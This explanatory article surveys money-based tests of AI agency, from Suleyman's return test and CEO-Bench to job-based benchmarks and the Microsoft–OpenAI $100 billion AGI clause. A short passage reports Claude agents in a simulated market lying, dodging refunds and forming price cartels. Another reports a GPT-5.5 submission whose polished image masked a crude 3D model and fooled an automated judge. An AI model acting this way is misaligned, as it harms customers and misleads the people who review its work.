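# Economic tests of AI agency: from the employment test to turning $100,000 into $1 million

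## What a test framed in money measures

Economic tests of AI agency judge an artificial intelligence system by the financial results of its work. Depending on the test, they measure whether somebody would pay for its output, how much the system earns, how much it can multiply a starting sum, or whether it can cover its own bills. AI researchers and company executives have proposed several such tests as observable stand-ins for machine intelligence or usefulness. Their proposals often start from the oldest stand-in, a conversation game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950.

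### From conversation to action

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the interrogator has to say which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Most later versions simplify this to one person and one machine, and the interrogator has to identify the person. Turing guessed that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't judge the players by voice or appearance. The players may also boast about what they can do, but the interrogator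 "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

Language models can now win this game. In five-minute rounds run by Jones and Bergen (2025) for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the model what sort of person to play. Without that persona its rate fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The interrogators' behaviour supports him. Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, reports that only 12% of them tried questions about knowledge or reasoning, and that most of the reasons they gave concerned other things, such as style and the flow of the chat.

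The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that passing a conversational test reveals little about what a system can achieve, and proposed instructing an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million. By then developers were connecting language models to other software. An AI agent is an AI model given tools, such as a browser, email or a bank card, and left to pursue a goal over many steps. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe such systems as acting in the world, whereas earlier ones only responded to queries. If someone asks a chatbot how to sell phone cases, it writes a plan. An agent can also order the cases, and could lose money by ordering the wrong size.

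### Revenue, profit and return multiple

AI researchers usually compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmark scores are percentages, but the result of an economic test is a sum of money, and what the test measures depends largely on which sum the organisers choose.

Suppose an agent starts with $500. It buys 100 phone cases at $4 each, spends $50 on advertising, and sells every case for $7. Its revenue, the money that comes in from customers, is $700. Its profit, which is revenue minus costs, is $700 − $450 = $250. The agent now has $750, so its return multiple, the final amount divided by the starting amount, is 750 ÷ 500 = 1.5. A multiple of 1 means the agent ended with the same amount it started with, and a tenfold return is a multiple of 10.

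Now suppose the model's computing cost $300 and the organisers paid for it. The $250 is then the headline profit. The full-cost profit, which also subtracts computing and human help, is a loss of at least $50. It would be true to say either that the business grew its capital by half or that it lost money.

A multiple also needs a time limit. Savings at 5% a year grow tenfold too, in about 47 years.

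*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models $1 million in simulated cash and a fictional subscription-software company to run for 500 simulated days. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.63 million, a profit of $11.63 million and a return multiple of 12.6. Thirteen models finished even their best run with less than $1 million, a multiple below 1. These were the models of mid-2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

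### Four kinds of economic test

**Wage tests** measure whether someone would pay for the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and the files, and trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its version as the commissioned work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. That figure is more than a year old and predates Claude Fable 5, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

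Mazeika and colleagues also add up the prices of the projects an agent completes and call the total "dollars earned", out of a possible $143,991. No client pays the agent this money. The prices are what the work cost when humans did it, and they would presumably fall if software could do the same job in an afternoon. The researchers left out projects that require dealing with people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. The index therefore doesn't measure an agent's ability to win work, which for many freelancers is harder than doing it.

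**Total-profit tests** measure how much a system earns overall, which depends heavily on scale. A mediocre assistant that makes one cent of profit on each of a billion customers earns $10 million, and some of the credit belongs to the company that found the customers. Starting capital also matters, because anyone with $100 million in bonds at 5% collects $5 million a year without much skill.

**Return tests** account for starting capital by measuring the final sum as a multiple of the starting sum. Suleyman's proposal is of this kind. If all contestants start with the same sum, as in CEO-Bench, ranking them by profit or by multiple gives the same order. The rankings can differ when the starting sums differ. The phone-case agent's $250 profit is a multiple of 1.5 on $500 but only 1.05 on $5,000.

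A return test is also misleading when the stake is very small. Someone who spends $10 on a bucket and sponge, then washes ten cars in a day at $10 each, has made a tenfold return, but through labour rather than skilful investment. With so little capital, the test in effect measures wages, so the size of the stake matters as much as the multiple.

**Break-even tests** are about whether a system can pay for itself. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

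E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is the revenue an agent can expect over some period and C_op is the cost of operating it over the same period: model calls, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. A trading business has to pay for its stock as well. The phone-case agent fails, since $700 of revenue does not cover $450 of stock and advertising plus $300 of computing. Were the computing bill to drop to $200, the same agent with the same sales would pass. A pass can therefore come from cheaper computing with no improvement in the agent at all, and Qu and colleagues note that running costs are falling quickly. They also complain that there are no comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together.

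A simulation cannot show whether an agent can earn real money. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in real model fees, which its $12.63 million in simulated cash could not pay.

### Why money appeals as a measure

Tests scored in money are appealing partly because they have no maximum score. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built one of the best-known simulations, in which an agent manages a vending machine. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, its co-founder Lukas Petersson says that a score in dollars never saturates, because an agent can always make more. Axel Backlund, the other founder, adds that the last few points of a percentage benchmark are often noise, because 93 is no better than 92 when the questions contain faults. The host, Swyx, suggests that researchers drop percentages, "go straight for dollars", and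 call the result AGI (artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches humans across most cognitive work).

Petersson's point applies better to open markets than to all tests scored in money, since some of these have a maximum score. The Remote Labor Index stops at $143,991 because its list of projects is finite. CEO-Bench also has a limit, because its simulated economy has only as many customers as its programmers included. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that limit at $2.2 billion, and the best model reached only about half of one per cent of it.

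A test framed in money also makes customers the judges. Someone who buys a phone case is a stranger to the experiment, spends their own money, and has no reason to be kind, so they are harder to please than an interrogator going by the feel of a chat. Such customers are also hard to imitate. Mazeika and colleagues use trained evaluators in place of a client. Chen and colleagues give every simulated customer a fixed rule, under which the customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum that customer will accept at the price. They chose explicit rules because they saw that the language model playing the supplier in Andon Labs' vending simulation can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. Real buyers are imperfect judges too, since some will pay for the novelty of buying from an AI.

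A test framed in money also measures whether an agent can get many things right together. Suleyman's list for an online shop includes researching and designing a product, dealing with manufacturers, negotiating contracts and running the marketing. In CEO-Bench the agent has 34 tools, for pricing, advertising, product development, customer support, negotiation with large clients and more, and these decisions affect one another. Poor support damages the company's reputation, which slows the arrival of new customers. Costs tend to come immediately and revenue weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through its best completed run and finished with $33,000. A test that scored each skill separately could easily have missed whatever went wrong.

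The drawback is that the final cash balance does not show which skill failed. To find out, Chen and colleagues had to examine how much advertising money went to the most effective channel and how well each model forecast its own cash four weeks ahead. The stronger models did better on both.

### The gap between outcome and ability

A simple script achieved the highest balance in CEO-Bench. Chen and colleagues wrote it to keep prices fixed, concentrate on a few customer groups and adjust server capacity to recent use. It ended with $15.76 million, more than any of the 16 language models. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many settings of the script and reported the best one. But it does show that a program can make a large profit in this market without general intelligence, by relying on the intelligence of the people who wrote its rules and searched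 for good settings.

The return also depends on luck. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, finished one CEO-Bench run with $11.31 million and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. Counting each bankruptcy as zero, its average is $3.77 million, so its return multiple is 11.3 for the best run and 3.8 for the mean. Chen and colleagues rank models by the best of three runs. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's chance events, so much of the spread probably came from the model making different choices. In a real market, conditions vary too, and an experimenter who makes only one attempt will not know whether the run was lucky.

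Help is harder to see in a final balance. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff. Because those agents failed even with help, the help does little to change the verdict. If one had succeeded, the accounts would not have shown how much of the profit was due to the agent. The software around a model can also help or hinder it, though less visibly. When Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the researchers' minimal set-up to the two companies' coding products, Claude Code and Codex, both models did worse.

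An agent can also make money by breaking rules. In the Latent Space interview, the Andon Labs founders discuss Claude models that lied, avoided paying refunds and formed price cartels while competing in a simulated market. An unpaid refund raises an agent's profit by as much as an honest sale of the same size. Whether to count that money depends on what the test is for. Someone worried about what agents might do unsupervised may well want to include it, while someone deciding whether to hire an agent would want to exclude it.

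Market conditions change the result even when the agent behaves identically. Chen and colleagues reran their simulation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, and varied the strength of the competitor, whose product improvements keep raising customers' expectations. Weaker competition generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor made it much easier. They could make this comparison because they controlled the market, but the operator of a real shop can't remove a competitor to find out how much of last month's profit depended on that competitor's prices.

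## The employment test and later job-based criteria

Doing a job is a less noisy test of an AI than running a shop. A rival's price cut can quickly reduce a shop's profits but not a bookkeeper's wages, and the bookkeeper's employer can inspect the books. In his 2005 paper "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's conversation game with an "employment test", which would judge machines by whether they could do such jobs.

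### Nilsson's test

To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can perform acceptably. If a country had 1,500 kinds of job and machines could do 300 of them to an employer's satisfaction, the score would be 20%.

The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, reprints Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, which includes paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. They come from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Roughly half of the 22 need a body, so software without a robot could not score much above 50% on the sample. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult. He replied that humans do all of these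 jobs, so human-level AI should be able to do them too.

*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes that no individual human does all of these jobs, but adopts Nilsson's test as a working definition. It suggests listing important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. Exams are cheap to run but may be too easy. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the bar exam as a proxy for practising law, and notes that such proxies tend to be unexpectedly easy for AI compared with the real work.

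A high fraction would not by itself show general intelligence, because a company could write a separate program for each job, such as proofreading or inspecting engines. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of existing narrow programs that is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, and that might be unable to apply what it learned in one task to another. Adding programs until the bundle covered every job on the list would not give it that ability. Nilsson argued against building a separate program for each job in the 2005 paper. His abstract, which *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) quotes, calls for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do.

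Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), illustrates the reason with a challenge he had set researchers in 1996, to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building and stays on the job for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Its programmers couldn't foresee everything the people in the building would want, so the robot would have to learn some tasks there. Nilsson also borrowed the idea, from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable with methods it developed on the ones before. Today's agents are partly general in this sense, since a single model will attempt both an architect's drawing and a data analysis, but that doesn't show that an employer could teach one a job over a year.

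Nilsson reports that Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected the goal itself, arguing that human cognition is not in short supply, so nobody needs to manufacture more. Nilsson answered that employers will always want something cheaper than people. But the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that machines that replace workers, rather than assist them, could concentrate wealth and power and leave everyone else unable to improve their position. The employment test gives no credit for assisting workers, so software that let every nurse care for twice as many patients would not change the score.

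### Any work, every task, most work

Forty years before Nilsson's paper, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". The prediction was wrong. "Any work" is also a strict criterion that can't show partial progress, because machines fail it if there is a single job they can't do. Nilsson's test measures progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do.

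Surveys of experts added a cost condition. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 AI researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that kept perfect accounts for $500 an hour would satisfy Nilsson's test but not this definition, because many accountants charge less.

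The researchers asked a smaller group when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This question is logically close to the one about tasks, but the forecasts differed widely. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within about 45 years, and the same chance that they could take over every occupation only after about 120. Respondents may have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks, or they may not have thought hard about either date. In any case, forecasts that use one wording can't be substituted for forecasts that use the other.

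OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition, which later mattered in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, is stricter than Nilsson's because the systems must outperform people rather than do an acceptable job, but looser because they need to do so only for "most" work. The Charter does not specify whether "most" refers to job titles, workers, hours or pay, and the choice can affect whether a system qualifies.

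### Mann's economic Turing test

On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test". An employer takes on a contractor for one to three months in a particular job. If the employer decides to hire the contractor and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would run the test on a basket of jobs and set the threshold for transformative AI at half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

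The weighting works as follows. Add up the pay in the jobs where the machine passes, and divide by the pay in all the jobs. Take an invented town of 100 workers:

| Job | Workers | Pay each | Total pay | Does the agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Nurse | 20 | $70,000 | $1.4 million | No |
| Cook | 10 | $40,000 | $0.4 million | No |
| Bookkeeper | 10 | $50,000 | $0.5 million | Yes |
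| Programmer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | Yes |

The agent passes in two of five jobs, so Nilsson's fraction is 40%. Those two jobs employ only 30% of the workers but account for $3.5 million of the $6.5 million in pay, or 54%, which is above Mann's threshold.

An agent's score can also change with wages, even if its ability stays the same. Suppose competition from the agent halves programmers' pay. The two jobs now account for $2 million out of $5 million, or 40%, so the agent fails the test because it drove down programmers' pay. Anyone running the test would have to use wages from a date before the machines arrived.

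Mann's three-month trial period tests abilities that an exam leaves out. A contractor has to learn how the firm works, ask sensible questions and deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes. Hiding that the contractor is a machine would be awkward. It would need a name and a bank account, and it would have to delay returning its work, since finishing a month's bookkeeping in four minutes would raise suspicion.

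### The Remote Labor Index and GDPval

The closest published measurements use projects and tasks rather than whole periods of employment. The Remote Labor Index, for example, contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Clients paid an average of $600 per project. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, but some long projects raise the average to about 29 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

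The best agent's score, the share of projects on which its work was at least as good as the professional's, has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent or model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects.

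Some of the early rise reflects better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. But the models clearly improved too. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only about 4% even with more time and better software, and in July Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8.

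The scores are weak evidence of whether agents meet the surveys' condition of being cheaper than humans. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), well above the $600 a human cost. The true figure is lower, because the organisers chose a limit that most attempts would not reach. At a score of 41.3%, the same limit would give a cost of at most about $360. These figures exclude the work of identifying which deliverables are acceptable.

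That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it on older models, and tried it on newer ones. The automated judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed it on about 6%. One GPT-5.5 submission contained an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

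GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers more kinds of office work. It includes 44 occupations that people carry out largely on computers, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. A typical task is preparing a price quote for a medical-equipment customer. Tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and experts compare the AI's result with a professional's version.

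At launch, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. That score is ten months old and almost certainly understates what current models can do. A variant called GDPval-AA has newer results but uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on its second version in the summer of 2026, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Under the usual Elo formula, a 100-point gap means the stronger side wins about 64% of the time. In the original GDPval-AA, an AI judge compared models only with one another, so its ratings did not show how often a model matched a professional.

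Neither benchmark covers anything close to Nilsson's full list. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and other work that evaluators can judge by eye or ear, and GDPval leans towards research and writing. Neither includes dishwashing. The 41.3% and 74% results therefore don't show that Mann's 50% threshold is close or has already been passed.

### Tasks, jobs and adoption

Even within office work, a job may involve more than a list of tasks. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises a common method in which researchers divide a job into tasks, count those that software can do, and declare the whole occupation replaceable once the count passes a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

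An example from *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) shows how much depends on that threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one job advert, extracted six tasks, and estimated what share of each current AI could do. Regular reporting on personnel matters scored 0.6, building automated tools 0.5, gathering requirements 0.3, and three tasks involving dealings with colleagues and others 0.2 each. The average is 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.3 the job counts as automatable, and with 0.5 it doesn't, yet on these estimates AI could not fully do even one of the six tasks. (They are also a model's guesses from an advert, and nobody tried the work.)

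Errors also compound. If a job needed six tasks in a row and an agent had an independent 90% chance of doing each one acceptably, it would get through all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

The criticism applies more to task-counting studies than to Nilsson or Mann. Nilsson used the two words loosely, writing of "tasks or 'jobs'", but his score, like Mann's, counts jobs that a machine can do acceptably. The criticism applies directly to the benchmarks. Brand and Burnham note that the agent gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of results, with no client who changes their mind and no company policy to remember. If scores are high, they expect people to delegate more and spend more time checking, much as programmers already do, rather than whole professions to disappear.

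The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the hours a human needed went up, so a project's length seems to matter less than one might expect. If that holds elsewhere, a job differs from a project less in its hours than in the need to deal with other people and know the firm.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection, because the proposals mostly allow for it. Nilsson specified that a job counts if we are able to automate it, even if no one has, partly because many jobs disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips did. The 2017 survey likewise told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Mann's test needs a real employer, but only one for each role, and that employer doesn't know the contractor is a machine, so a dislike of software can't lower the score.

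Still, when employers who do know are slow to hire agents, the reason may be regulation or habit, or the agents may fall short in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI, the research group that also published Brand and Burnham's comparison, is an employer with little reason to resist AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which is encouraging for Mann's test, at least for short contracts. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

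## Microsoft and OpenAI's $100 billion definition of AGI

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft came to depend on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is too vague to establish whether AGI has arrived. In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed on a definition that looks easier to check, the ability to make about $100 billion in profit.

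### What each side could lose

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. In its announcement that July, OpenAI said it needed a great deal of money for computing but didn't want to shift its focus to building a product, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Once OpenAI achieved AGI, exclusive rights to the technology would return to OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, this was probably an easy concession to make at the time.

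The concession became more costly as the partnership grew. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI came to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Reuters notes that these payments would essentially stop once OpenAI reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration based on one high-performing model.

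If The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* is right about the contract, Microsoft also could not build its own AGI to replace OpenAI's. By June 2025, Microsoft wanted the contract's AGI clause removed and OpenAI was refusing, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025).

It is unclear how much Microsoft would have lost, because the companies had not published the agreement and news reports differed. According to Arab News, Microsoft would lose access to AGI. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who had told The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

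### Where the $100 billion came from

The Information reported the profit figure in December 2024, from documents OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI required systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that OpenAI could owe its first backers, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

The word "maximum" refers to OpenAI's cap on what these investors could receive. Microsoft's share of the total was $92 billion at the time, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the same figure appears as a target in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, which became public in court in May 2026. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, so the target was about seven times its investment.

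The threshold therefore measured what OpenAI might owe its investors, and nobody seems to have derived it from an estimate of what a human-level AI could earn. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, its share would have been $46 billion, and a system able to earn roughly $54 billion would have counted as AGI. The Decoder adds that Microsoft's figure later rose, which would have made AGI harder to reach without any change in the technology.

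This sum makes commercial sense. If OpenAI could end Microsoft's exclusive rights only once its technology was valuable enough to repay all its investors in full, it could not use a merely impressive model to leave the deal. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine had already imagined how such an arrangement might end, in a 2023 passage that Willison quotes. In it, OpenAI's board pays the investors their capped return and parts ways with them, and its superintelligence then creates such abundance that nobody needs any Microsoft products.

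The published accounts seem to disagree about who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The Decoder describes the profit condition as a second definition, "Sufficient AGI", which the companies added to the original clause in 2023. OpenAI's board would determine whether its AI met the condition, but Microsoft had a right of approval. Nolan, however, states that OpenAI alone could declare AGI. Perhaps OpenAI could declare AGI by itself but needed Microsoft's agreement for "Sufficient AGI".

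### Proving an ability to earn

According to The Decoder, the AI only had to be capable of generating the profits. The outlet also reported that OpenAI was losing money in December 2024 and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. A condition based on actual profits would therefore have put AGI many years away, however good the models became.

But it is hard to show that a system could earn $100 billion before it has done so. Suppose OpenAI built an agent that keeps company accounts. In a trial, 1,000 firms each pay $20,000 for a year's bookkeeping, which costs OpenAI $10,000 per firm to provide, so OpenAI makes a profit of $10 million. To make $100 billion at the same rate, it would need 10 million firms for one year, or a million firms for ten years. The trial would show that the agent can keep accounts and that 1,000 firms will pay for it, but not that millions of others would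 pay the same price. If a rival's product forced the price down to $10,000, the profit would disappear even though the agent was just as good at bookkeeping.

The reported wording gives no time limit, so a product that makes $1 billion a year would reach the threshold in a century.

OpenAI could have set a test that didn't depend on customers by adding up what people charge for all the work its systems can do, much as the Remote Labor Index does for freelance projects. But the total would have the same weakness as the index's "dollars earned", since it relies on the prices people charge, and it would leave out the cost of running the software.

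The price investors will pay for OpenAI shares is another possible kind of evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors at that price presumably expect OpenAI to earn far more than $100 billion eventually. However, they are also paying for models OpenAI has yet to build, while the reported definition covered only systems it had already developed.

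To dispute any of this evidence and keep its exclusive rights, Microsoft would have had to argue that OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion, was not capable of making $100 billion for its investors.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft on 28 October. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including any models developed after AGI, now ran through 2032. Nolan counts the panel as a win for Microsoft, and it did remove the risk that OpenAI would end the payments on its own judgement.

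It was less clear what the panel would judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing no definition, criteria or list of members. If the $100 billion condition still applied, the panel would have needed people who could forecast prices and competition as well as people who understood AI.

The same agreement may have made the old formula unusable. It turned OpenAI's profit-making arm into a company that could issue ordinary shares, which usually have no maximum payout. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company while OpenAI was still making losses. The stake was worth roughly $135 billion, about ten times what Microsoft had invested and more than the $92 billion it had aimed for.

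On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. They didn't repeat the definition, so it is unclear from the statement whether the profit threshold still applied after October.

Two months later the question lost most of its importance. In a revision that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The main changes were these:

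| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, continuing through 2032 | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
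| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |

Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are probably right, since neither the payments nor the main licence now depends on AGI. But the announcement doesn't mention AGI, and it leaves open whether a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's rights to research methods before 2030.

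AGI may still matter in another of OpenAI's contracts. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft, and Reuters cites a report that much of Amazon's contribution could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. OpenAI has since put off any public listing until 2027.

### Why a contract would use a number

Lawyers have good reasons to prefer a number to a phrase like "most economically valuable work". Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay investors to take on the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague early agreements led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered after a hurricane in 2008. Later bonds used triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs sometimes make part of the price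 depend on whether the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

Actual profit would be a trigger of this kind, because an auditor can find it in the accounts (with some argument over what to include). The 2023 definition instead relied on the ability to make a profit. It contained a precise figure, but someone would still have had to estimate whether OpenAI's systems could reach it, and the two parties had opposite interests in the answer.

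Even a definition based on actual profit would be a poor test of general intelligence. Google has made well over $100 billion from search advertising, and few people would call its search engine AGI. A company could also build a system that matches humans at every kind of office work and make almost no profit, if competitors with equally good systems drove prices down to the cost of computing. Most of the benefit would then go to customers. Reuters raises another problem with economic definitions, that legal or ethical objections might slow the use of a capable system.

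Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested a different economic measure, 10% annual growth in the world economy. The Decoder quotes him as calling it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to declare that it has reached AGI. His measure would count gains to customers as well as to AI companies, and governments publish the figures. But it would respond very slowly, since businesses everywhere would have to reorganise around AI before growth came near 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world had hardly noticed, which could not both be true by Nadella's measure.

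### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI's recent results show how far profit can diverge from the quality of a company's models. Its quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's assessment that the company "remains far off from profitability".

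OpenAI's loss did shrink relative to revenue, from about $1.50 per dollar in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. But the adjusted third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

Pricing affected these results directly. OpenAI cut its prices to win business customers, and The Straits Times credits the cuts, along with new models and agents, with helping the company regain momentum. Lower prices reduce the profit on each sale, so they raise total profit only if they attract enough customers. Some of OpenAI's revenue also has little to do with how well its models work. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it said this business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026,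 *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

Market share is difficult to measure. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was about $17 billion, but 金融界 notes that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. A contract based on profit would need accounting rules as well as a threshold, though the treatment of partner sales affects revenue much more than profit.

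Computing costs matter here, as they do in a break-even test. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss imply costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter. If cheaper computing and other savings had halved those costs, the company would still have lost about $450 million. Stopping the development of new models would also have cut costs, and might have made profits look better for a while without improving OpenAI's AI.

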